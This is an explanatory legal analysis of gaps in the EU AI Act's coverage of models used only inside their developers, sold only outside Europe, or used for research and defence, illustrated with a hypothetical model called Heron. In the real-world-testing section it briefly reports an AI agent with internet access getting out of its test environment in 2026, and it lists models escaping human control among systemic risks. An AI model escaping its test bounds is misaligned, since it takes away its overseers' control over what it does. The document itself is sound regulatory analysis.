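# Gaps in the EU AI Act: models deployed outside Europe, internal use by AI developers, and military use

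## What the AI Act regulates and what brings its rules into force for a given model

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the EU published the final text in July 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It bans a short list of practices such as social scoring, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems (for example, software that filters job applications or decides who gets a loan), and requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. During the negotiations, the member states and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The Act takes full effect in August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

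Most duties under the AI Act begin when someone puts an AI system or model on the European market, or puts a system to use in Europe. A developer that releases a model only outside Europe, or keeps it for its own staff, may never trigger these duties. Armed forces and security services have a separate exemption. The size of these gaps depends on a few definitions, and lawyers disagree about how to read some of them.

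### A law built like product law

EU product law works mainly by controlling entry to a market. A company that makes toys, lifts or medical devices takes on most of its duties when it first supplies the product in the EU, and importers, distributors and inspectors then have their own roles. The AI Act adopts this scheme and its vocabulary. *Article 3*, on the European Commission's website, defines terms including importer, distributor, conformity assessment, CE marking and product recall.

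The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, is based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That article lets the EU harmonise national laws to support the internal market. Article 1 of the AI Act accordingly gives the Act's purpose as "to improve the functioning of the internal market", alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

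Rules that apply only once a product is placed on the market work well for most products, because a lift that never leaves the factory, for example, cannot injure a customer. They fit AI models poorly, because a model can do a great deal while only its maker has access to it, such as writing the maker's software, running its experiments and probing computer networks. Much of the argument about the gaps comes from this mismatch.

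The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the provisions behind the three gaps. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the text with every change marked, shows none in Article 2(1), which sets the scope, or in the exclusions for military use, scientific research and work before release. Legal arguments about these provisions that predate the amendment therefore still concern the current wording.

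### Systems, models and who answers for them

The Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can become part of many different systems. The model is the trained core, which the European Commission's answers to common questions say becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a GPT model. An AI agent, software that acts on its surroundings by calling other programs, will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system too.

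The Commission's guidelines also give a rule of thumb for which models count as general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission says this is roughly the compute used to train a model with one billion parameters, so the category includes models far less capable than the most advanced ones.

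A provider is whoever develops or commissions a system or model and then "places it on the market" under its own name or, in the case of a system, puts it into service. The Act's duties for models fall on providers, and under the literal wording of Article 3, a company that trains a model but never markets it is not yet its provider. Somebody who adapts another company's model does not usually become a provider. In the Commission's view, they become one only if the modification took more than a third of the compute used for the original training.

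A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system "under its authority", unless the use is private and non-professional. A bank that runs a credit-scoring tool is a deployer, and an AI company in Europe whose employees use its own assistant presumably is too. The definition mentions only systems, so using a model that is not part of a system does not make anyone a deployer under the Act.

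### The events that bring the Act into play

Placing on the market means making a system or a general-purpose model available on the EU market for the first time. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for money or for free. Almost any form of supply counts. The Commission's list includes downloads, cloud services, integration into an application, and access through an API, an interface that lets one program call another over the internet. The Commission also counts some uses inside a company, based on *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act.

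Putting into service is a separate event, defined as supplying an AI system for first use to a deployer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The phrase also comes from product law. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, to support the point that the concept extends the law beyond the moment of supply to the first use by an end user in the EU. A company can put a tool it built into service without ever selling it. But this definition, too, covers systems and not models.

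Article 2(1) uses these terms to list who the Act applies to. Point (a) covers providers that place systems or general-purpose models on the EU market or put systems into service there, wherever they are based. Point (b) covers deployers of systems who are located in the EU, and point (c) covers providers and deployers of systems who are outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The remaining points add importers and distributors, manufacturers who sell an AI system together with their own product, the EU representatives of foreign providers, and affected persons in the EU. Only point (a) mentions models, and it applies to their providers only when they place a model on the EU market, whereas systems can bring the Act into play in several ways.

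| Event | AI system | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| A provider places it on the EU market | Yes, point (a) | Yes, point (a) |
| A provider puts it into service in the EU, for a deployer or for itself | Yes, point (a) | No mention |
| A deployer located in the EU uses it | Yes, point (b) | No mention |
| Provider or deployer is abroad, but the output is used in the EU | Yes, point (c) | No mention |

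Article 1 makes the same distinction. For AI systems, it covers rules on placing them on the market, putting them into service and using them. For models, it covers only rules on placing them on the market. Much of the dispute about internal use is over whether a model that cannot trigger the Act by itself can do so through the system its developer builds around it.

Other paragraphs of Article 2 narrow the Act's scope. The military exclusion, Article 2(3), exempts AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The scientific research exclusion, Article 2(6), exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The pre-market exclusion, Article 2(8), exempts research, testing and development before AI reaches the market or enters service.

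### Two tiers of duties for models

Every provider of a general-purpose model has the duties in *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
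- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before they market the model. The two documentation duties do not apply if a provider releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters.

Providers of models with systemic risk have additional obligations, and the open-source exception does not apply to them. Article 55 requires them to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, and to report serious incidents. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant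 impact on the EU market through their reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples include help with chemical or biological attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, and models that escape human control.

Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, presumes that a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. That is a hundred times the rule-of-thumb figure for a general-purpose model. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, and may argue that the model does not belong in the category. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *Recital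 111*, in the same edition, says the threshold should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and the Commission is reviewing it.

A training run of 3 × 10^25 operations crosses the threshold for the compute presumption whether the finished model goes to customers in Lyon, customers in Texas or nobody. Whether anyone then owes the duties in Article 55 is a separate question, because those duties fall on providers. The European Commission's explanations are not quite consistent. In one place it describes the duty to notify as covering models with systemic risk "to be placed on the EU market"; in another it writes that providers must notify it "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models", without mentioning a market.

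Article 55 also requires providers to deal with risks from a model's "development", which suggests that they must do some of this work before release. A company that intends to sell a model in Europe may well have duties in the months before launch, but Pistillo warns against concluding from this that a company with no such intention has any.

### Dates and enforcement

The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not use its enforcement powers, so it relied on "technical compliance dialogues", in which providers explained how they assess and reduce risks. It promised leniency to companies that had signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can use to show compliance. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, but models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The deadline therefore depends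 on when a model entered the EU market, and the timetable does not clearly cover models that never entered it.

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the AI Office is also responsible where one company provides both the system and its underlying model, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That would include an AI developer's assistant built on its own model. The Office can demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, though these powers make most sense for models that customers already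 have.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, though the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment means that a developer makes a model or system available for use only inside its own organisation. The term comes from AI safety research, not from the Act. Unlike in testing, staff use the model for their actual work, for example in research or in the legal or personnel department. A developer may deploy a model internally before releasing it, or may never release it.

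Internal use matters because the most capable model at any given time is often one that outsiders cannot use. Pistillo notes that OpenAI ran GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Safety researchers worry most about companies using their best model to help design, train or improve the next one. They fear that progress could then speed up until people can no longer understand or check what they are building. Companies are openly working towards automating AI research. In 2025 OpenAI announced the goal of an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

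California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their most advanced models. The AI Act has no such explicit requirement, and Pistillo calls the Act's coverage of internal deployment an open question.

### One model in four situations

Suppose a company in California, with an office in Dublin, trains a general-purpose model called Heron using 3 × 10^25 operations. In each of the following situations, Heron has the same abilities and is above the compute threshold.

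**Sold in Europe.** The company sells access to Heron to customers across the EU. Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers "irrespective of whether" they are based in the Union, so both tiers of duties apply. The only doubt is about the period before launch, because Article 55 refers to "development" but the pre-market exclusion covers work "prior to" a model's arrival on the market.

**Sold only in the United States.** The company turns European customers away. The definition of placing on the market includes the words "on the Union market", which seem to exclude Heron. But Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign AI systems whose "output" is used in the Union, and an American consultancy might run a system built on Heron and send the resulting report to a client in Belgium.

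**Used only by the developer's staff.** Engineers in San Francisco and Dublin use Heron to write code and to design its successor. "Putting into service" includes "own use in the Union", but the term applies only to AI systems, not to models. The scientific research exclusion covers AI with the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. It is unclear whether that describes a company's work on its next product.

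A developer might supply a model only to a European defence ministry. The AI Act's military exclusion covers AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" but does not mention models. The exclusion may also stop applying to a system if the ministry lends it to the border police, because the system may then no longer be used "exclusively" for those purposes.

Models rarely stay in one of these situations. The company's engineers might use Heron internally for its first months before it goes on sale in America. It might be released in Europe some weeks later and have a military version by the end of the year. The Act could apply to Heron at some of those stages and not at others.

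### Three positions

Some lawyers hold that the Act already covers uses of this kind when its provisions are read together. Pistillo reads it this way and, after considering the objections, concludes that the Act applies to internal use unless the developer built and deployed the model or system solely for scientific research and development.

Others think that the Act does not cover these uses and should not. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, states that the Act "only regulates AI models that are placed on the EU market", but does not argue for that limit. A defence of the Act's limits could instead rest on other countries' right to regulate their own markets, the member states' responsibility for national security, or the wish to leave room for research, which the European Commission gives as the reason for the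 research exemptions.

Someone could also accept the narrow reading but consider it a defect that legislators should fix, for instance by explicitly naming internal use, as California did. Positions can differ from gap to gap. The same person could think that the Act covers the engineers in Dublin, that Europe should not regulate sales in Texas, and that the military exclusion is too broad.

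## The case that the Act already covers AI used inside its developer's company

The argument that the Act already covers internal use is easiest to make for the engineers in Dublin. They work in the EU and use Heron for business, and Article 2 does not exclude internal use as such. Matteo Pistillo's memorandum of December 2025 contains the fullest argument for coverage. He revised it for a legal commentary as *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), where he still treats the question as open.

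The argument has to show that the Act applies when a developer uses a *system* internally, and that it then also applies to the *model* inside the system. The first step alone would achieve little, because the rules for systems depend on what people use them for. The Act imposes many duties for software that ranks job applicants, but hardly any for a coding assistant. The European Commission cites an estimate, made while it was preparing the proposal, that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The duties that matter most for internal research, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting the model against theft, fall on providers of models.

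### Four routes for systems

Pistillo's first route runs through "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for the provider's "own use in the Union". The words "own use" do most of the work. They show that the drafters had thought of companies that build a tool and keep it, and the definition of an AI system makes no distinction between tools for customers and tools for staff. Pistillo reads "supply" as making available, so giving employees access would be enough. The use must also match the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use that the provider intends. If a developer means a system for its own staff, that is arguably its purpose. (The definition refers to instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and an in-house tool may have little of this, but that seems a minor difficulty.)

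Pistillo notes that it is unclear how the words "in the Union" will be interpreted. Heron may run in a data centre in Oregon while an engineer in Dublin types the requests, which is use in the Union only if the user's location counts rather than the machine's. Counting the user's location seems better, since otherwise a company could escape coverage by renting servers abroad. But even on that reading, this route covers only internal use in Europe, so the company could avoid it by closing Heron to the Dublin office and letting only San Francisco use it.

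The second route treats internal use as "placing on the market". It would be the most valuable of the four if it worked, because that phrase applies to models as well as systems. Pistillo relies on the term "commercial activity" in the phrase's definition. The Act does not explain the term, so Pistillo looks for its meaning elsewhere in EU law. The Blue Guide on product rules describes it as providing goods "in a business related context", and the EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation includes goods "for use in the business of the operator or trader itself". On this reading, an assistant that speeds up the staff's work could count as supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even if nobody outside the company uses it.

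Pistillo himself has doubts about this reading. It strains the natural meaning of placing something on a market, and it nearly erases the difference between the Act's two triggers. Placing on the market would cover every internal use in a business, and putting into service would add only uses unrelated to business. Legislators who define two events usually mean two different things. Pistillo also points out that the Act describes own use as happening "in the Union" but making available as happening "on the Union market". A tool on the Dublin office's network is plainly in the Union, but it takes some effort to see it as on the Union market.

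Point (b) of Article 2(1) offers a third route to coverage, because it applies the Act to deployers established or located in the EU. The definition of "deployer" does not restrict what counts as "using" a system, so a company can be both the provider and the deployer of the same system. The system can have been built anywhere. Pistillo gives the example of technical staff in the EU who use a coding agent that their employer developed overseas and made available to its staff worldwide. This route avoids the puzzle about servers in Oregon, because point (b) depends on where the deployer is, not where the use takes place.

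The deployer is presumably the company and not the engineer, since she uses the agent under the company's authority. The company must therefore be established or located in the EU, and an office in Dublin should satisfy that requirement. The larger problem is that being a deployer does not make anyone responsible for evaluating Heron, because under the Act only systems have deployers, and Heron is a model.

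The last route applies to systems that stay abroad. Point (c) covers foreign providers and deployers if a system's "output" is used in the Union, and internal systems produce output too. Pistillo imagines a developer that runs a powerful research system outside the EU and shares the results with its European staff, who then use them. On this reading, the company that closed Heron to its Dublin office would still come under the Act if its San Francisco office emailed Heron's findings to Dublin.

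It is hard to say when something stops being "output". Suppose Heron writes code in San Francisco, an engineer edits it, and the code becomes part of a product used across Europe. If that counts as output used in the Union, the Act covers almost any internal use by a company with European customers, which would be a strange result for a law whose scope is so carefully limited by market and territory. If only unedited results count, the company can avoid the Act by having someone rewrite them. Pistillo's example is one of the easier cases, because staff receive the research results directly.

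Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a short summary of the memorandum, says that internal models and systems are "not obviously within the scope" of the Act, but also that Article 2(1) sets a "clear-cut rule" that does not distinguish between internal and external systems. The first description is closer to the text. Still, there is a good case that the Act covers internal use by staff in Europe. The ordinary meanings of "own use" and "using" include it, and the definitions contain no limit that would exclude it.

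### How the model follows the system

Article 2(1)(a) includes the phrase "putting into service" for systems but not for models, and the omission looks deliberate. Pistillo discussed this omission in his memorandum under the objections to coverage, then moved the discussion to the arguments in favour in the 2026 version. He answers the point with recital 97 in both versions.

*Recital 97* deals with a provider that "integrates an own model into its own AI system". Once that system reaches the market or enters service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". For Heron, the reasoning would go like this:

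1. The company connects Heron to a chat window, its code and its computing cluster. Heron is now part of an AI system.
2. The company gives its staff in Dublin access. It has put the system into service for its own use in the Union.
3. Under the recital, Heron counts as placed on the market, although nobody has sold it.
4. The company is therefore Heron's provider. Because Heron is above the compute threshold, the duties in Article 55 apply.

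The first step, showing that a model has been built into a system, is rarely in doubt, because a model needs tools and permissions to do useful work. Pistillo notes that a system that automates AI research may need computing power, the developer's code and information about its algorithms. His example is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. The company says AlphaEvolve made its data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models inside AlphaEvolve. Pistillo accepts that a model nobody has built into a system stays outside the Act until its release, but he considers this a small exception.

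He also argues that the opposite reading would have perverse results, because the Act would apply to internal systems built on narrow models, which are usually less capable, but not to those built on general-purpose models, which can pose systemic risk. This somewhat overstates the problem. A system built on a general-purpose model is still a system, so the rules for systems would apply to it even if the rules for models did not. But those rules demand little of an AI research assistant, so the company's most capable model could still have almost no duties attached. Pistillo mentions a possible defence of that outcome. In a 2024 commentary on Article 2, Van Eecke and Regenhardt describe the duties for models as a "light" version of those for systems. If that is right, the legislators may never have meant the duties for models to reach further.

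The recital's statement that the duties for models should "continue to apply" alongside those for systems also causes some difficulty. Duties can only continue if they have already begun, so the drafters may have been thinking of a model that was already on sale and later became part of a product. But then they would not have needed to declare that the model counts as placed on the market. Pistillo tentatively suggests that the recital might explain why Article 2(1)(a) does not mention "putting into service" for models, since the legislators may have thought that integration already covered it.

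Even if the recital does bring models under the Act, it does so only when the system is placed on the market or put into service. Having a deployer in the EU, or output used there, does not by itself meet that condition. If Heron is used only in San Francisco and its results are sent to Dublin, the rules for systems may apply, but the recital gives no clear reason to treat Heron itself as placed on the Union market. "Own use in the Union" is the only route to Article 55 that does not depend on stretching the word "market".

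### The exception for purely internal processes

The recital then limits this with an exception. The duties for models "should in any case not apply" when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided that these are "not essential" for supplying others with a product or service and that they do not affect the rights of natural persons. The exception applies only if both conditions are met.

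The exception for some internal processes supports the case for coverage in one respect, since it implies that the duties apply to others. It would make little sense if internal use could never amount to placing a model on the market.

The exception's scope depends on the word "essential", which the Act does not define. A model that plans the office's holiday rota is not essential to anything the company sells, but one that writes and checks most of the code for its paid assistant probably is. Using a model to design the next one falls somewhere in between. The company could argue that its current customers would get the same service without that work. Someone who favours coverage would reply that an AI developer's business is releasing new models, so research on the next one is as essential as anything it does. The condition about rights is easier to apply in the personnel department, where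 a model might help decide who gets promoted, than in a research team.

The recital adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", because of their potentially serious effects. Since this sentence directly follows the exception for internal processes, it seems to limit that exception to models without systemic risk. A sceptic could instead read "the relevant obligations" as whatever the Act imposes anyway, which would make the sentence little more than a reminder. "Always" could also mean that the duties apply even if a provider never places the model on the market, but that would contradict Article 2(1)(a), which a recital cannot do.

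In late 2024 the European Commission adopted the narrower reading of the exception. It explained in a set of questions and answers that a model used in its provider's own system counts as placed on the market unless three conditions all hold. The use must be purely internal and not essential to serving others, it must not affect people's rights, and the model must not be one with systemic risk. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a later edition of the same answers, keeps all three conditions. On this view the exception could never cover Heron, so nobody would need to decide whether research on its successor is essential.

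The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) are less clear. They give nine examples of placing a model on the market. The last is using a model for internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service" to others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This restates the recital's exception as a case the Act covers, but does not mention systemic risk separately. The passage on integration quotes the recital's sentence about a provider integrating its own model into its own system, but not the sentence with "always".

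Pistillo cites this example to support the second route, but quotes only the words about internal processes. The example's two conditions make it much narrower than he needs.

The table compares the three texts for a model that its developer has built into its own system and put into service in the EU.

| Internal use | Recital 97 | Questions and answers | Guidelines of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
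| A small general-purpose model sorts the company's invoices | Exempt | Exempt | Not among the examples |
| A small general-purpose model ranks job applicants in Dublin | Duties apply | Duties apply | Duties apply |
| A model with systemic risk does work that the company's paid service depends on | Duties apply | Duties apply | Duties apply |
| A model with systemic risk does research that no current service depends on and that affects nobody's rights | Depends on how one reads "always" | Duties apply | Not among the examples |

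The last row is the one that matters for AI research. The guidelines offer only examples, and the European Commission insists on judging each case separately, so it would be wrong to read them as a retreat. When discussing models first supplied outside the EU, the Commission also says it aims for all general-purpose models "used in the Union" to comply with the Act, which suggests that the Act covers internal use. But a developer who wanted to rely on the exception would find the guidelines more useful than the answers from a few months earlier.

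### How much a recital and guidelines can support

A recital explains a law's provisions but is not itself a provision. Pistillo cites the Court of Justice's judgment in Case C-215/88, which says a recital "may cast light on the interpretation" of a legal rule. He also recognizes that recitals have limits. Recital 109 could be read as exempting anyone who *uses* a model for scientific research, even if they did not develop it for that purpose. Pistillo rejects this reading because it would depart from the wording of Article 2(6), and he lists judgments from 1998 to 2025 in support.

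An opponent can use the same principle against recital 97. A tool that never leaves its developer has arguably not been on any market, so the recital would change the rule instead of explaining it. Pistillo's side can answer that the definition of placing on the market is open enough to need explaining, since it includes supply for "use" and supply free of charge.

The recital is more convincing for products than for internal tools. When a company sells a chatbot, the public gets access to the model inside it, so the recital only states the obvious. An internal tool gives the public no such access, so the argument relies on the recital to treat the model as being on the market. If a court gave the recital little weight, developers would not necessarily benefit in every respect, because the exception for internal processes also appears only in the recital. The court would then have to decide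 from the definition whether internal use can count as supply on the Union market.

The guidelines are not binding, but the European Commission has promised to base its enforcement on them. A developer that disagrees with them therefore risks an investigation, and may then wait years for a court judgment. The questions and answers contain no such promise, so the Commission could abandon them most easily, although they are its clearest statement that models with systemic risk cannot use the exception.

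### Duties that begin before release

Another argument for coverage, based on the model's lifecycle, avoids most of these difficulties but works only for models that reach the European market. Under recital 114, providers should deal with systemic risks along the "entire model's lifecycle", and recital 115 refers to the lifecycle in connection with cybersecurity. If the lifecycle begins well before release, the providers' duties also begin then.

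The European Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, the main run in which the model acquires its general abilities from a large amount of data. Smaller experimental runs beforehand do not count. The provider's later development of the model, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle, and its different stages are not separate models. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously from the start of the pre-training run, with more thorough measures at regular intervals and "before key decisions". Giving a model to the whole staff seems like a key decision, though the Commission does not mention it as an example.

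Notification can come even earlier. Companies allocate computing power to a training run in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run starts and to notify the Commission soon afterwards if the model will cross the compute threshold. The AI Office would then know about a model like Heron months before anyone inside or outside the company could use it.

The weak point is the word "provider". Read literally, the Act means that a model has no provider until it reaches the market, so nobody bears the duties before then. The European Commission gets around this by referring to models "intended for" the market, and it adds that the AI Office expects to start talking to providers early in development. The pre-market exclusion in Article 2(8) supports the opposite reading, but a company that plans to sell its model in Europe would be unwise to rely on it. Once the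 model is on sale, the company is certainly its provider, and the AI Office can ask what it did about systemic risks from the pre-training run onwards. If the company skipped a risk assessment during development, it would be hard to produce one months later.

Suppose that in January the company behind Heron gives its staff a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), and in June it starts selling the finished model in Europe. It is normal for companies to use a model internally before releasing it. Pistillo quotes the AI company Anthropic's account of deploying several snapshots of its model Claude Opus 4.6 internally late in training, with "increasingly broad uptake as time went on". He also cites a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public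 ones.

In the Commission's view, the January checkpoint and the June product are one model, however much training came in between. The company therefore has to assess the checkpoint's systemic risks while its staff are using it, and protect it against theft. These duties attach to the model, so they apply whether the staff are in Dublin or San Francisco. This is the strongest part of the case for coverage, and it does not depend on recital 97 or on a ruling about what "in the Union" means. Not every duty applies before release, though. For example, the summary of training content is required only for models that the provider has placed on the market.

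If the company never releases Heron and never meant to, the lifecycle argument does not help, because there is no market launch for the duties to precede. Coverage then depends on the longer argument, that is, on whether the Dublin staff's use counts as own use, whether Heron is integrated into a system, and whether the exception for internal processes applies. If only the San Francisco staff use Heron, that argument fails at the first step because nobody uses the model in the EU.

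The company might also plan a European release and then change its mind. As the Commission describes them, the duties before release apply to models intended for the market, so they would presumably end when the company dropped its plan. If it decided Heron was too dangerous to sell but kept using it in San Francisco, it could be free of those duties when they were most needed.

A company may also sell a model derived from one it hasn't released. Developers often train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. The European Commission interprets "model" broadly because, it says, techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If the small model counts as a further development of the large one, they share a lifecycle, and selling the small one would bring the large one's internal use under the Act. A small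 model with a large pre-training run of its own looks more like a new model, in which case the large one's internal use stays outside the Act.

Suppose Heron is on sale in Europe and the company builds a successor by continuing to train from Heron's parameters. The Commission treats the successor as the same model, even if it has a new name. The company's existing duties for Heron therefore cover the new version while staff try it out, whether or not the company ever sells it.

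If the company instead starts a new large pre-training run, with Heron writing the code and generating some of the data, the successor is a new model with its own lifecycle. Using it internally before its release raises the same questions. But the company still has its duties for Heron, and Heron's work on the successor is a use of Heron. Article 55 covers risks from a model's use as well as its development, so the company should have to consider what might go wrong when Heron helps design a more capable model. The company's duties for Heron stop covering this work once the successor is good enough to take it over.

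## The case that internal use and research fall outside the Act

Many people assume the Act does not cover AI like Heron's successor, which runs on a research cluster and has no customers. The European Commission's page on digital strategy describes the law as "not applicable to any activities related to AI research, testing, and development" before AI is marketed or in operation. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero likewise considers the Act "largely not applicable to research activities". Wernick and Meding (2026) quote both statements in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* and think they are too optimistic.

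Most of the detailed legal arguments against coverage come from Pistillo, who sets them out to answer them, so a lawyer for the company could probably strengthen some of them. The company could also concede that the assistant its Dublin staff use is an AI system in service in the EU, since few duties follow from that, and dispute only whether the Act covers the model.

### A definition with an exception for research

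Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market from its definition of a general-purpose AI model. This helps the company more than the absence of "putting into service" for models in Article 2(1)(a), because it affects Heron's legal status and not only how the Act treats the company's conduct. While Heron is a research model, it is not legally a general-purpose model, so it cannot be a model with systemic risk either, however much compute went into it.

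The exception could also defeat the argument from integration. The sentence on integration in *Recital 97* concerns "the provider of a general-purpose AI model", so it does not apply if Heron is not yet such a model. If the definition and the recital conflict, the definition takes precedence. The recital also supports the company's position by stating that the duties for models "should apply once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market".

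This argument is circular. The exception lasts only until the model is placed on the market, and supporters of coverage think the company does that when it builds Heron into a system and gives it to staff. If they are right, the exception ends that day, and otherwise the company hardly needs it. Article 3(63) might still sway a judge who was already reluctant to let a recital decide the matter.

The phrase "used for research" is also unclear. It could mean research on the model, such as measuring how Heron behaves after a change in its training, or research using the model, such as having Heron write code for its successor. "Prototyping" suggests work on the model itself. An engine that powers a factory is not a prototype, even if the factory makes engines. The recital adds that research, development and prototyping must be the model's "sole purpose". Heron would not meet this condition if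 it also drafted contracts for the legal department, although the article itself does not contain the word "sole".

Wernick and Meding doubt that prototyping could ever be the only purpose of a model with systemic risk. They also suggest that general-purpose models have research exceptions separate from those in Article 2. This second claim seems doubtful, since Articles 2(6) and 2(8) refer to "AI models" without excluding any.

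The exception applies "before" release, so it could protect Heron permanently if the company never releases the model. The drafters probably had a temporary phase in mind, because the recital goes on to require compliance when a model reaches the market "following such activities", but they did not write a time limit. The Commission's view that duties start with the large pre-training run is also hard to reconcile with the exception, because the model is still in development at that stage.

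### Whether first internal use ends the development phase

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". This clearly exempts some of the work a company does before anyone uses the result. Pistillo divides that work into planning and experiments, pre-training, and the later training that improves the base model, and notes that the exclusion could cover all of it or only parts.

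For AI systems, the protection seems to end when staff in the EU start using the system, because that use puts it into service. Recital 25, which explains the research exclusions, confirms that a company must comply with the Act once a system is put into service as a result of the company's research. Pistillo concludes that Article 2(8) draws the same boundary as Article 2(1), and Apollo Research presents it as support for covering internal deployment.

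The company has a stronger argument for models. Only systems can be put into service, so the exclusion ends for a model only when it is placed on the market, however long the company has used it internally. But the exclusion in Article 2(8) applies to activities, not models. It covers evaluating Heron or training it further, because those are testing or development, but it doesn't cover using Heron to draft contracts at any stage.

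AI research is harder to classify. When Heron writes training code for its successor, that is development activity on a model that has not reached the market, and the exclusion covers "any" such activity. The best reply relies on recital 25, under which "any other AI system" that people may use for research and development, apart from systems made solely for scientific research, "should remain subject to the provisions of this Regulation". On this reading, the work on the successor is exempt but the tool is not, just as a laboratory's experiments can be free of product rules while its centrifuge still has to meet them. Since the recital mentions only systems, the company could answer that the model inside the tool stays exempt, which brings the dispute back to integration.

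Companies also tend to use and test a new model at the same time. Anthropic's staff, for example, received snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation", according to the document that Pistillo quotes. A company could call the whole rollout a test. That is plausible when twenty volunteers spend a week reporting faults, but much less so once most engineers depend on the model for their ordinary work.

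*Balancing Innovation and Regulation* (Bizzaro and Napolitano, 2025), in describing the research exclusions, explains putting AI into operation as "actual use beyond research and testing". On this reading, an agent used only for research would never be put into service, which would help the company a good deal. But the reading is hard to reconcile with Article 2(6), which exempts AI "put into service" for scientific research. That phrase would make no sense if use in research could never count as putting into service.

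### Testing in real-world conditions

Article 2(8) ends with a limit: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." Article 3(57) defines such testing as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. But Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026) point out in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* that the Act does not define real-world conditions themselves.

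Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that records what doctors and patients say in a hospital room and sends the data to the developer's laboratory. The doctors never see a result. They think this may already be real-world testing if the developer is trying out the system's ability to diagnose, even though nobody acts on the diagnosis. If the developer only wants to check the hardware or the data connection, the system may still be in development.

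For an AI developer, much depends on whether its own network counts as a laboratory. Engineers who try out a coding agent on an isolated copy of the code are probably still working in a laboratory. If they let the agent change the code behind the company's paid service, they are testing it for its intended purpose on a service that real customers rely on. An agent with an internet connection can also get out of a test environment without anyone planning it. This happened in the summer of 2026, and lawyers now disagree about how Article 2(8) applies to those tests.

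Losing the exclusion does not by itself create a duty. Wernick and Meding explain that developers of high-risk systems must either meet the Act's conditions for real-world testing, such as drawing up a testing plan, or test in a "regulatory sandbox", where they can experiment under an authority's supervision. A coding agent is not normally a high-risk system, so these rules would not normally apply to it. Anyone seeking to hold its developer to the duties for models would still have to show that the model had reached the EU market.

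### What "solely for science" requires

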